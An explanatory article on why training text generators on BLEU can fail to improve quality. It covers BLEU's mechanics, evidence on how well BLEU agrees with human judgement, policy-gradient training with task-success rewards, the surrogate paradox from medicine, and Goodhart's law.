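# Text-overlap metrics and task-success rewards: why training on BLEU can fail to improve quality, and what rewarding completed tasks changes

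## What do BLEU and a task-success reward each measure?

BLEU measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much a machine-written text overlaps with one a person wrote for the same purpose. Kishore Papineni and three colleagues introduced it in 2002 for machine translation, where it counts the short word sequences that a system's translation shares with a human translator's. A task-success reward instead depends on whether the text achieved something, such as a correct answer to a sum, a completed booking or an agreed deal. Either score can serve as a reward, the number that reinforcement learning trains a system to maximize on average.

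Neither BLEU nor a task-success reward measures exactly what people want from a text. What they want is the target, and the evidence for it comes from careful human judgement or from what people manage to do with the text. A measurable score used in place of the target is a proxy. Training raises the proxy, but the target may not improve. In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), Wu, Schuster and colleagues at Google reported that tuning a translation system for BLEU raised its score, but human raters saw no matching improvement.

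### Many good texts, few references

A sentence has many acceptable translations, and nobody has a list of them all. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, give this as the reason translation is hard to evaluate, and they extend the point to most tasks in which a system writes text. Someone who wants a message about a postponed meeting would accept "the meeting was moved to Friday", "they rescheduled the meeting for Friday" or dozens of other versions. A test set usually contains only one of them, called the reference.

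The obvious remedy is to have people judge the output, which researchers have done in several ways. The 1966 ALPAC report on machine translation already separated intelligibility from fidelity. Later evaluators used the terms fluency (whether the text reads naturally) and adequacy (whether it carries the meaning of the source). In 2006, participants in WMT, an annual machine translation conference with a contest, graded both on five-point scales. From 2008 to 2016 WMT relied on rankings of competing outputs, and in 2017 it adopted a continuous scale that focuses on adequacy. Side-by-side comparison remains common elsewhere. Users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, see two replies to the same request and say which they prefer. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses those choices to evaluate automatic scores.

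Freitag and colleagues preferred to have raters mark errors. In their version of the Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) scheme, a professional translator highlights each error in a segment (usually a sentence), names its category and grades its severity. A major error adds 5 penalty points and a minor one adds 1, except that a minor punctuation error adds 0.1. A segment too garbled to analyse gets 25 points, and one with no errors gets a perfect score of zero.

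The rating method can change how translations rank. In the English–German data that Freitag and colleagues re-annotated, one of three human translations came last among ten entries in WMT's own ratings, which researchers and translators gave on a scale of 0 to 100. The MQM raters ranked the same translation third, behind only the other two human ones. So describing the target as "human judges" is too vague without saying who judged and how.

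Even careful raters disagree about details. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) compared rounds of human error marking on the same translations and found an overlap between the marked stretches of at most 0.51, on a scale where 1 means identical marks. A single human score for a single sentence is therefore noisy. Comparisons of whole systems are less affected, because two raters can mark an error's boundaries differently and still agree that the sentence is bad, and because averaging over many sentences smooths out much of the raters' individual taste.

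Human evaluation is also expensive. The six MQM raters for English–German each worked through about 7,000 segments. Raters in WMT's 2026 evaluation only had to mark error spans and grade them minor or major, but they still marked 561,481 errors across 48 systems (*In the Blind*, 2026). A developer who wants to know the same day whether a change helped cannot commission an evaluation like this, whereas BLEU could be computed in seconds at almost no cost.

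### How BLEU works

BLEU stands for Bilingual Evaluation Understudy. It uses n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. For each *n* from 1 to 4, the precision $p_n$ is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Under a rule called clipping, an n-gram counts no more often than it occurs in the reference. Suppose the reference is "the meeting was moved to Friday" and the output is "the the the the the the". Without clipping, the one-word precision would be 6/6. With clipping, it is 1/6, because the reference contains "the" only once.

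BLEU then takes the geometric mean of the four precisions and multiplies it by a brevity penalty, BP:

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP}\cdot (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1-r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

Here *c* is the length of the output in words and *r* the length of the reference. Without the penalty, a system could score well by writing only the few words it was most likely to get right. The designers took one-word matches as a sign of adequacy and longer matches as a sign of fluency.

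Suppose the reference is "the meeting was moved to Friday", and a calendar program reads each output and books the day it finds. The table shows the BLEU calculation for four outputs, with the program's booking in the last column.

| Output | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | $p_3$ | $p_4$ | BP | BLEU | Day booked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "the meeting was moved to Monday" | 5/6 | 4/5 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.76 | Monday |
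| B: "they rescheduled the meeting for Friday" | 3/6 | 1/5 | 0/4 | 0/3 | 1 | 0 | Friday |
| C: "the meeting was shifted to Friday" | 5/6 | 3/5 | 1/4 | 0/3 | 1 | 0 | Friday |
| D: "the meeting was moved" | 4/4 | 3/3 | 2/2 | 1/1 | 0.61 | 0.61 | none |

Output A's four precisions multiply to 1/3, so their geometric mean is about 0.76. Output B shares no three-word sequence with the reference, so one of its precisions is zero, which makes its geometric mean zero. Yet A gives the wrong day for the meeting and B does not. An MQM rater would presumably mark "Monday" as a major accuracy error and find no errors in B.

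Output C differs from the reference by one harmless synonym. Because the synonym is in the middle of the sentence, it breaks every four-word sequence, while the wrong day in A is at the end and breaks only one. If A had ended in "Fri" instead of "Monday", its score would still be 0.76. BLEU measures how much of the output's wording matches one particular text, in order, and has no term for how much a word matters to the reader.

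Some of this harshness comes from applying BLEU to single sentences, which it was not designed for. BLEU normally pools the matches and totals over a whole test set before dividing, and Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, notes that zero counts are then rare. For single sentences, researchers usually apply smoothing, which replaces the zeros with small positive values. For example, adding one to the matches and to the totals for sequences of two words or more raises B's score from zero to about 0.30, still below A's score of about 0.80.

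Adding references helps more, because an n-gram may match any of them. With "they rescheduled the meeting to Friday" as a second reference, output B's score rises from 0 to about 0.54 without smoothing. Post found the same effect on a real system. The same English–Finnish output from an online translator scored 22.04 with one reference and 25.25 with two (BLEU scores are often multiplied by 100). Post also showed that common differences in how researchers split the reference into words can change a score by as much as 1.8 points, more than many of the gains that papers report. A BLEU score is therefore hard to interpret without its settings, and scores from different test sets are not comparable.

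ROUGE is a summarisation metric closely related to BLEU. *ROUGE* (2004) describes four variants that count the n-grams, word sequences or word pairs a machine summary shares with human-written summaries. ROUGE leans towards recall, the share of the reference that reappears in the output, whereas BLEU uses precision, the share of the output that appears in the reference.

### Scoring the result instead of the wording

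Scoring the outputs by whether the calendar program books Friday ranks them differently from BLEU. An output scores 1 if the program books Friday and 0 otherwise, so B and C score 1, and A and D score 0. This score is a task-success reward, which depends on whether the text achieved its goal, regardless of how closely it resembles a reference. The program, person or rule that decides whether the task succeeded is called the checker.

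The idea has a precedent in human evaluation. Freitag and colleagues mention researchers who tested translations by having readers answer comprehension questions, and others who removed words from a reference and had readers restore them with the machine translation as a hint. Both methods treat a translation as good if a reader can use it to complete a task. Reinforcement learning also needs a checker fast enough to run on every output the system produces in training, and a program is by far the most convenient option.

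*Tulu 3* (2024), the training recipe for a family of open language models, has the reward in its plainest form. For a request *x* and a response *y*,

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if the checker finds } y \text{ correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

with α set to 10. For school-level word problems the checker extracts the last number in the response and compares it with the stored answer. For requests with explicit constraints on the response, a small program tests whether the response meets each one. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, adds the case of computer code, where the checker runs the program against a set of tests and reports whether it passes.

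The word-problem checker also uses a reference of a sort, the correct number, which someone had to supply. Unlike BLEU, it compares only the final answer, which determines whether the problem has been solved, and ignores the working and phrasing. Two responses with almost no words in common receive the same reward if both end in the correct number.

Many recent papers use the term "verifiable rewards", which only partly overlaps with task success. Chang and colleagues treat BLEU as a verifiable reward because a program can compute it by a fixed, transparent rule. Under the definition used here, BLEU is still a reference score, because a text can score high without completing any task.

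A checker also has to find the result in the text before judging it. *Tulu 3* reports that models often gave answers to competition mathematics problems in the wrong format, so its checker looks for the answer in three different ways. This change could raise a model's reported score by up to 10 points, even though the model was no better at mathematics. A checker also doesn't measure anything outside its rule. If the calendar program searches only for the name of a day, it gives full marks to "Friday meeting Friday go".

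### Training on examples and training on a score

Most text generators begin with likelihood training, which involves neither BLEU nor a checker. The model reads texts that people wrote and learns to give high probability to each next word. For a reference $w_1, \dots, w_T$ written in response to an input *x*, training minimises

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}, x)$$

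where θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. If the model has read "the meeting was moved to" and gives "Friday" a probability of 0.2, that word adds about 1.6 to the loss; at a probability of 0.9 it would add about 0.1. The method is stable and makes good use of data, since every word of every example carries a lesson.

In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) criticized likelihood training for two reasons. The first, which they called exposure bias, is that the model always continues human-written text in training but continues its own text in use, where it has had no practice at recovering from its mistakes. The second is that researchers trained models on the probability of the next word but judged them by a different measure, such as BLEU. Wu and colleagues made the related point that likelihood training never shows the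 model wrong outputs, so it doesn't explicitly encourage the model to rank a nearly correct output above nonsense.

BLEU cannot simply replace the loss in ordinary training, which adjusts the parameters in small steps and uses the slope of the loss to find the direction that improves it. BLEU has no useful slope because it depends on which words the model outputs. A slight change to the parameters usually leaves the words and the score unchanged, and when a word does change, the score jumps.

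Policy gradient methods get around this by working with the average reward over the outputs that the model might produce:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{y} p_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(y)$$

The reward *r*(*y*) of any one output is a fixed number. What varies smoothly with the parameters is the probability of producing that output. The slope of a probability equals the probability times the slope of its logarithm, and so

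$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[\,(r(y) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

In practice, the computer samples one or more outputs, scores each, and adjusts the parameters to make outputs with a reward above *b* more probable and those with a reward below it less probable. The number *b*, called the baseline, is usually an estimate of the average reward. Because probabilities sum to 1, subtracting a constant from the reward does not change the slope on average, but it makes an estimate from a few samples much less erratic. Ranzato and colleagues trained a small separate predictor to supply the baseline, while Wu and colleagues used the mean reward of 15 sampled translations. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which most systems with verifiable rewards had adopted by 2025. GRPO uses the mean reward of a group of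 outputs sampled for the same question as the baseline, and divides each output's difference from it by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

This procedure never calculates the slope of *r*, so *r* can be any score, smooth or not, whether it comes from a formula, a calendar program or a person pressing a button. Suppose the model has sampled outputs A and B from the earlier example. Wu and colleagues found BLEU awkward for single sentences and used a substitute they called GLEU, which pools all the n-grams of one to four words, calculates precision and recall, and keeps the smaller. Output A matches 14 of 18 n-grams and scores 0.78, while output B matches 4 of 18 and scores 0.22. A is above the mean of 0.50, so the update makes its "Monday" more probable. With the calendar program as the reward, A scores 0 and B scores 1. The mean is again 0.50, but the same algorithm now makes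 B more probable.

Reward training in this literature nearly always follows likelihood training, because policy gradient works poorly on an untrained model. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are $10^{40}$ possible ten-word outputs, and a model that starts by choosing words at random will almost never produce one that deserves a reward. Ranzato and colleagues could not get such a run to converge in any reasonable time. They instead started from a model trained on likelihood and gradually replaced that objective with the reward, first for the last two or three words of each sentence and then for more. Wu and colleagues also completed likelihood training before introducing the reward, and even then kept a small likelihood term in the objective to stabilise training.

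BLEU was a natural first choice for that second stage because researchers used it to compare translation systems. In 2018, Post called it the field's dominant metric and credited it, alongside larger manual evaluations, with guiding a decade and a half of improvement. How well it agrees with human judgement is a separate question. If a paper was going to report BLEU anyway, training on something else looked like an avoidable disadvantage. Wu and colleagues call the BLEU score the "task reward", which shows how closely the metric had become identified with the task.

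## How closely does BLEU agree with human judgement?

BLEU became the standard metric for translation because it seemed to rank systems in much the same order as human judges did. Researchers have tested this many times by collecting human ratings of texts that systems have already produced and calculating the correlation between those ratings and the BLEU scores. A correlation of 1 means the two rise together perfectly, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative value means one tends to fall as the other rises. The results depend heavily on whether each score describes a whole system or a single sentence.

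### Whole systems and single sentences

A system-level comparison uses each system's BLEU score and average human rating over the whole test set, while a sentence-level comparison uses a score and a rating for every sentence.

A simple model shows why the first kind of agreement can be high while the second is low. Suppose that a sentence's score equals its true quality plus an error that is mostly luck, such as whether the system happened to pick the same synonym as the reference. If quality has a standard deviation of 1 across sentences and the error has a standard deviation of 3, the correlation between score and quality is $1/\sqrt{1+9}$, or about 0.32. Over a test set of *n* sentences, most of the luck cancels out, and the correlation across systems becomes

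$$r = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + d^2 + 9/n}}$$

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the systems' average quality, and *d* is the standard deviation of any bias that affects all of a system's sentences alike. With *s* = 0.3, no bias and 2,000 sentences, the correlation is 0.98, so a score that measures the quality of single sentences poorly can still rank systems almost perfectly. BLEU pools its counts instead of averaging sentence scores, but random errors cancel out in much the same way.

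That high correlation drops to 0.60 if the systems are closer in quality, with *s* = 0.05. It drops to 0.70 if *s* stays at 0.3 but there is a bias *d* of the same size. A longer test set hardly helps in that case, because *d* does not shrink as *n* grows.

The error on a single sentence is large partly because very different sentences can get the same BLEU score. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006), in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, counted some of them. BLEU accounts for word order only through matching sequences, so one can cut a sentence between any two neighbouring words that do not match a pair in the reference and shuffle the pieces without losing a match. A sentence of *k* words with *b* matching pairs gives *k* − *b* pieces, which can be arranged in (*k* − *b*)! orders. Output B from the earlier example, "they rescheduled the meeting for Friday",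 has six words and one matching pair, so it can be arranged in 120 orders without losing a match, including "Friday for they the meeting rescheduled".

Callison-Burch and colleagues' example had 18 words and punctuation marks and 10 matching pairs, which gives 40,320 orders. For some sentences from a leading system of 2005, the number exceeded $10^{73}$. The number falls as an output gets closer to the reference. Output A, which has the wrong day at the end, has only two. No working system would produce most of these shuffles, so although the count shows how little BLEU can distinguish, it doesn't measure how often BLEU misleads in practice.

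The broadest evidence on BLEU in practice comes from *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (Reiter, 2018), which collected 284 correlations between BLEU and human judgement from 34 papers. The review graded them by a standard used in medicine to decide whether a measurement such as viral load can stand in for longer or better life. A correlation of at least 0.85 counts as high, 0.70 to 0.85 as medium, and anything lower as low. For machine translation, most correlations for whole systems were medium or high, but those for individual texts were poor. For systems that generate text from other inputs, the correlations were poor at both levels.

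Even the system-level results varied widely. At WMT, BLEU's correlation with human judgement for German–English news translation was 0.12 in 2008 and 0.90 in 2013. For English–German it was −0.43 in 2009 and 0.83 in 2013. The languages, the genre and the general method of human ranking were the same, so the differences must come from the particular systems, the texts or the details of the human evaluation.

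### How the choice of systems changes the correlation

Callison-Burch and colleagues had already found that one unusual system can greatly weaken BLEU's correlation with human judgement. In a 2005 Arabic–English evaluation by NIST, the US standards institute, the entry that human judges rated best came sixth of seven by BLEU. English speakers who knew no Arabic had helped to produce it by choosing among machine translations of each phrase and editing the result. The other six entries came from statistical systems of the same type, trained on the same data. BLEU accounted for 14% of the variation in adequacy ratings across all seven entries, and 87% when the unusual entry was excluded.

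One sentence from that evaluation shows how the human-assisted entry lost BLEU points. Where the reference read that an Iranian minister "would boycott" a conference, the entry read that he "will not attend". Judges gave the entry's version 5 and 4 out of 5 for adequacy. A rival version had a similar number of matches with the reference but left out the boycott, and the judges gave it 3 and 2.

The same bias affected a fully automatic system. Callison-Burch and colleagues compared Systran, which translated by hand-written rules, with two statistical systems. They weakened one of the statistical systems by training it on 1/64 of the data, which brought its BLEU score down to slightly above Systran's. Three judges then rated 300 sentences from each system, and they rated Systran's output far higher than its BLEU score implied. A rule-based system may translate well in wording that the reference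 doesn't share, and *d* stands for this kind of bias in the model.

Unusual systems can also make BLEU look better than it is. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, re-examined the WMT 2019 data after removing outliers, which are systems whose human ratings are far from the median. Most metrics give a very bad system a low score, and that one easy success can dominate the correlation with human ratings. The table shows the effect of removing outliers on the results for BLEU and chrF, a similar metric that counts shared sequences of characters instead of words and so gives some credit for a word with a different ending.

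| Language pair | Outliers removed | BLEU, before → after | chrF, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 2 of 22 | 0.97 → 0.81 | 0.98 → 0.88 |
| English–Kazakh | 2 of 11 | 0.85 → 0.58 | 0.97 → 0.90 |
| Chinese–English | 2 of 15 | 0.90 → 0.81 | 0.96 → 0.84 |
| English–Finnish | 1 of 12 | 0.97 → 0.94 | 0.99 → 0.97 |
| Gujarati–English | 1 of 11 | 0.83 → 0.97 | 0.95 → 0.96 |

The last row shows the opposite change because most metrics scored the Gujarati outlier too high. Outliers distorted the correlation most for YiSi-2, a metric that compares a translation with its source text. Its correlation with human ratings for English–German was 0.92 with the two outliers, both bad systems, and −0.01 without them. Correlations from small samples are also unreliable. For German–English, BLEU's correlation with human ratings was 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth but −1 for the top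 four.

Researchers usually want to know whether a new system with a higher BLEU score is better than the old one, so Mathur and colleagues compared 1,362 pairs of systems. Where the BLEU difference was statistically significant but less than 3 points, human raters found no significant difference in more than half of the pairs. Even at 3 to 5 points, about a quarter of the pairs were of similar quality. Most papers at the time reported gains of 1 to 2 points, which corresponded to a real improvement only about half the time. When BLEU showed no significant difference, human raters still preferred one system in half of the pairs. Some of these disagreements may be due to rater error, since the analysis treated WMT's ratings on a scale of 0 to 100 as the truth.

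### How the reference changes the ranking

Human translators tend to keep the word order and phrasing of the source, a habit linguists call translationese. In *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020) suspected that reference translations written this way favour systems with the same habit. They asked linguists to paraphrase WMT's English–German reference as much as possible without changing its meaning, and rescored the 22 systems from 2019 against the paraphrase. BLEU's rank correlation with the human ratings rose from 0.72 with the official reference to 0.79 with the paraphrase.

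Human raters scored the paraphrase slightly lower for adequacy than the official reference, at 81.8 out of 100 against 85.3. Adding a second ordinary translation did not produce the same gain as the paraphrase. A newly commissioned reference gave a correlation of 0.76 alone and 0.75 combined with the official one. Extra references raise BLEU scores, as in the meeting example, but two translators may share habits.

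The effect was clearest among the best systems. Human judges preferred Facebook's entry, but when scored against the official reference it ranked sixth of the top seven by BLEU, with 43.6. Against the paraphrase its score fell to 15.1, the highest of the seven. The word sequences it most often shared with the official reference were stock phrases, such as the German for "he said", while those it most often shared with the paraphrase were names and facts, such as "Wheeling, West Virginia".

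Freitag and colleagues also tested three systems of their own. One had learned only from translated sentence pairs, and the other two used extra German text to make their output more natural. Raters gave the plain system 84.5 and the others 86.1 and 87.8. With the official reference, the plain system had the highest BLEU score, 39.4 against 34.6 and 37.9. With the paraphrased reference, BLEU ranked the systems in the same order as the raters, but the scores were 12.5, 12.7 and 12.9, and gaps that small are weak evidence by themselves. Because BLEU can rank the lowest-rated system first, researchers who relied on it may have discarded methods that improved translation.

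### Replies in a conversation

A conversational reply can take many more forms than a translation, because people can disagree or change the subject. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which someone suggests seeing a movie. In the recorded reply, the other person declines and proposes something active, while a system's reply is to accept and mention a film about Turing. Both replies are sensible, but they have no words in common.

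Liu and colleagues asked 25 volunteers to rate replies from 1 to 5 and excluded two whose ratings agreed poorly with the rest. Each of two datasets supplied 20 conversations, and each conversation had five replies: one by a person, one chosen at random and three from different systems. The rank correlation between BLEU and the ratings was 0.34 on Twitter conversations. On technical support chats about the Ubuntu operating system, it was 0.12, too small to distinguish from zero with 100 replies. The volunteers agreed closely with each other. When Liu and colleagues split them at random into two groups, the groups' average ratings had a correlation of about 0.95.

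Even the Twitter figure overstates BLEU's agreement with people. Only four replies scored above one billionth, so almost all the variation came from smoothing, which gave a tiny amount of credit for shorter matches. A version of BLEU that counts only single words and word pairs did slightly better, at 0.36, but that figure fell to 0.20 once punctuation and common function words were removed. Some of its agreement with people therefore came from words that hardly affect the meaning.

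Liu and colleagues expected BLEU to do better where a system only has to put a fixed message into words. The result also does not apply to every kind of chatbot, since Chang and colleagues found that BLEU agreed surprisingly well with people's preferences among answers to general requests.

### Does BLEU predict whether a translation works?

Human ratings judge a translation's text, but people or programs may also need to use the translation for a task. Reiter found just one paper that compared system-level BLEU scores with task outcomes, and all its correlations were low or negative. Moghe, Sherborne and colleagues later tested nine metrics on individual translations that a program had to use (*Extrinsic Evaluation of Machine Translation Metrics*, 2022).

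In each test, a machine translated a sentence or passage into English, and a program trained on English then processed the translation. One program turned questions about flights into database queries, another found answers in a passage, and a third kept track of what a customer wanted during a booking conversation. Moghe and colleagues used only cases the program had handled correctly in the original English, so that a failure would suggest a translation error. For each metric, they chose a cut-off score and checked whether the translations above it were the ones that worked. They measured the agreement with a coefficient that runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship.

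BLEU reached 0.18 for the database queries, 0.12 for the questions and 0.08 for the bookings. The best single result from any metric was 0.26, from a neural network trained on human ratings. Moghe and colleagues regard anything below 0.3 as negligible.

Their examples show why a general quality score is a poor guide to success. One translation of a flight request left out "United Airlines" but still got a good score from COMET-DA, another metric trained on human ratings. In the bookings, writing "Lester" for "Leicester" recorded the wrong place, while leaving out a polite phrase did no harm. BLEU has the same weakness because it weights all words equally.

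The programs, rather than the translations, caused between 5% and 25% of the errors that Moghe and colleagues checked by hand. For example, the flight program could not handle "direct" where the original had "nonstop". Even a perfect measure of translation quality would therefore have scored below 1. The experiment also provides little evidence about whole systems, where averaging might have revealed a stronger relationship.

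### BLEU among current metrics

WMT holds a regular contest for automatic evaluation. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared dozens of metrics with human ratings. The table gives averages over the 14 language pairs that had reference translations. The system-level figure measures how well a metric agrees with the raters on which of two systems is better, taking statistical uncertainty into account. The segment-level figure does the same for two translations of one passage, and counts ties. Neither figure is a correlation coefficient, so they are not comparable with the earlier figures.

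| Metric | Method | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | language model asked for a grade | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4 | language model asked for a grade | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 | similarity of word meanings to the reference | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | shared character sequences | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | shared word sequences | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| COMET-22 | neural network trained on human ratings | 0.709 | 0.539 |
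| Control | uses the translation alone, without source or reference | 0.572 | 0.494 |

BLEU was thus well behind the best language models at ranking systems, but ahead of them on single passages. The single-passage result was surprising because WMT's 2022 report on metrics was subtitled "Stop using BLEU – neural metrics are better and more robust". It is less impressive, however, because the control came within 0.05 of BLEU without any information about what the translation was supposed to mean.

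Lavie and colleagues could not fully explain the change. They point out that the 2025 texts were harder, covered more languages and came in longer, paragraph-like segments. Longer segments probably help BLEU, because luck with individual words matters less in a paragraph than in a sentence. Some of the translation systems had also been tuned to score well on learned metrics. When they excluded systems that might have been tuned this way, COMET-22's system-level agreement with human judgement rose to 0.770, about the same as BLEU's 0.769.

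BLEU still depended heavily on the quality of its references. Its system-level agreement with human judgement was 0.15 lower for language pairs with poor references than for those with good ones, whereas GPT-4.1's was only 0.03 lower. Small gains were also still hard to interpret. A difference of 0.87 points was usually statistically significant for BLEU itself, but a difference of 3.0 points was needed for 80% confidence that human raters would also find a significant difference.

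WMT (2026) continued the contest, focusing on judging translations in context. The organisers' headline finding, listed in the references of *Hy-MT3* (2026), was that compact open models are competitive evaluators.

There is still a reasonable case for BLEU because it takes little compute, is reproducible, and is informative when similar systems differ by a large margin. Callison-Burch and colleagues recommended it for tracking broad changes to one system and for comparing systems that work in similar ways. Reiter accepted it for rejecting bad ideas during development, but not as the main evidence that a method works. WMT is similarly cautious about automatic scores in general, and *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) states that human evaluation will supersede its automatic ranking.

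Callison-Burch and colleagues also approved of using BLEU to tune a system's settings until a better metric existed. Correlations between BLEU and human judgement on existing outputs cannot show whether that is safe, because tuning changes the outputs.

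## Why can a score that tracks quality stop tracking it once it is optimised?

When researchers compare BLEU with human ratings, the systems differ partly because some have more data or a better design. These advantages tend to improve both meaning and wording, so BLEU can rank the systems well while measuring only the wording. But training on BLEU with policy gradient makes any output with an above-average score more probable, regardless of why it scored well. The easiest way to raise BLEU may have little to do with what made earlier systems better.

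### A model with two ingredients

A small invented model shows the mechanism. Suppose that a system's BLEU score depends equally on *m*, how much of the source's meaning it preserves, and *w*, how closely its wording matches the habits of the reference translators:

$$\text{BLEU} = 0.5\,m + 0.5\,w$$

Training can change both, but only by a limited amount:

$$9(\Delta m)^2 + (\Delta w)^2 = 1$$

The 9 makes meaning harder to improve. Training could add at most 1/3 to *m* if it changed only *m*, but could add 1 to *w* if it changed only *w*. This difference is plausible for translation, because a system can pick up common phrases by counting them but needs a better analysis of the source to get the day of a meeting right.

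BLEU is highest when a little more budget would raise it by the same amount whether it went to *m* or to *w*, which happens when Δ*w* = 9Δ*m*. The limit then becomes 90(Δ*m*)² = 1, so Δ*m* is about 0.105 and Δ*w* about 0.949. Most of the change is in wording. Training on *m* directly would have improved meaning by 0.333, about three times as much.

So far, training on BLEU has only been inefficient. It becomes harmful if imitating the reference's wording makes a text slightly worse, which can happen when that wording is stiff and too close to the source language. Suppose true quality is *m* − 0.2*w*. The table compares three training objectives under the same limit.

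| Objective | Δ*m* | Δ*w* | Change in BLEU | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.105 | 0.949 | +0.527 | −0.084 |
| Meaning, *m* | 0.333 | 0 | +0.167 | +0.333 |
| Quality, *m* − 0.2*w* | 0.286 | −0.514 | −0.114 | +0.389 |

Training on BLEU raises BLEU the most, but it is also the only training that lowers quality. The training that is best for quality lowers BLEU, so a developer who judged by BLEU would reject it.

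The correlation between BLEU and quality across earlier systems would not have revealed the problem. If those systems improved *m* and *w* equally, raising both by *t* would raise BLEU by *t* and quality by 0.8*t*, so the two would correlate perfectly. Real systems would be less regular. But if the shared improvement has a standard deviation of 1 across systems, and *m* and *w* each also vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.3, the correlation is still about 0.95, above the 0.85 that Reiter's review counted as high.

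### The surrogate paradox

Medical researchers met this problem when they used a quick measurement, called a surrogate endpoint, in place of an outcome such as survival. After a heart attack, patients with disturbed heart rhythms are more likely to die of heart problems. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial therefore tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats would save lives. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues, 2026) reviews the results. In the trial, 755 patients received either encainide or flecainide, and 743 received a placebo. The trial ended early, after an average of 10 months, because patients on the drugs were dying at 2.5 times the rate of those on the placebo. The drugs slow electrical conduction in the heart, which can set off dangerous rhythms in muscle that is short of blood.

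Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, named this pattern the surrogate paradox: a treatment improves the surrogate, a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, and yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, list three ways it can arise, and each has a counterpart in text generation:

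- The treatment may harm the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate, as the heart drugs did. BLEU training could make a translation stiff, which BLEU doesn't measure.
- Something else may influence both surrogate and outcome. A BLEU score doesn't make a translation good. In the model, the two rise together across earlier systems because better systems preserve more meaning.
- The benefits may fall on different individuals. Training could raise BLEU on sentences whose quality stays the same, while other sentences get worse.

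A stricter test than correlation already existed. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed that a measurement should count as a surrogate only if a valid test for a treatment effect on it is also a valid test for an effect on the true outcome. In practice, this requires that once one knows a patient's surrogate measurements, knowing which treatment the patient received adds nothing to the prediction of the outcome. The surrogate must also carry some information about the outcome. A translation of the main condition to text training would be

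$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality} \mid \text{BLEU}, \text{training method}] = \mathbb{E}[\text{quality} \mid \text{BLEU}]$$

Two systems with the same BLEU score should then be equally good on average, regardless of how developers trained them. This is not true in the model, where a system that gained 0.527 in BLEU by improving *m* and *w* equally would gain 0.42 in quality, while the BLEU-trained system with the same score loses 0.084. Callison-Burch and colleagues found a real case in which judges rated the rule-based Systran far above a statistical system with a slightly higher BLEU score.

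Prentice stressed that a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. Blood pressure might stand in for heart disease when comparing blood-pressure drugs, but it is unlikely to work for cholesterol drugs, which affect the heart by another route. Similarly, BLEU might be adequate for comparing two likelihood-trained systems of similar design but inadequate for comparing either with a system trained on BLEU, so evidence that it works for the first comparison doesn't show that it works for the second.

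Few measurements could pass such a test. A 2024 checklist, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, describes Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but of limited use in practice. Passing would not rule out the paradox, which Chen and colleagues showed can occur even with surrogates that meet the formal criteria proposed before theirs. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues favour looking across many trials of a treatment to see whether its effects on the surrogate predict its effects on the outcome. For BLEU, this would mean training many systems on it and comparing the changes in score with the changes in human ratings.

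### Goodhart's law

Outside medicine, this problem is usually called Goodhart's law. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a regular statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it for control. The familiar version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with this wording and Marilyn Strathern with making it popular.

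Neither sentence explains why the relationship collapses. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart occurs because selecting outputs by an imperfect score selects partly for quality and partly for lucky errors in the score. In the earlier example of single-sentence scores, quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the error has a standard deviation of 3. If a system samples 16 translations and keeps the one with the highest score, that translation's score is on average 5.6 above the mean, but its quality is only 0.56 above. Choosing by quality itself would have raised quality by 1.77 on average.

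This variant is unavoidable with an imperfect score, but in the example it only wastes effort. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest form to beat, because someone who knows how large the errors tend to be can discount the score accordingly. El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) that the outcome depends on how often very large errors occur. If such errors are common enough, the highest scores mostly reflect error, and raising the score further can stop helping the goal (a "weak" Goodhart's law) or harm it (a "strong" one).

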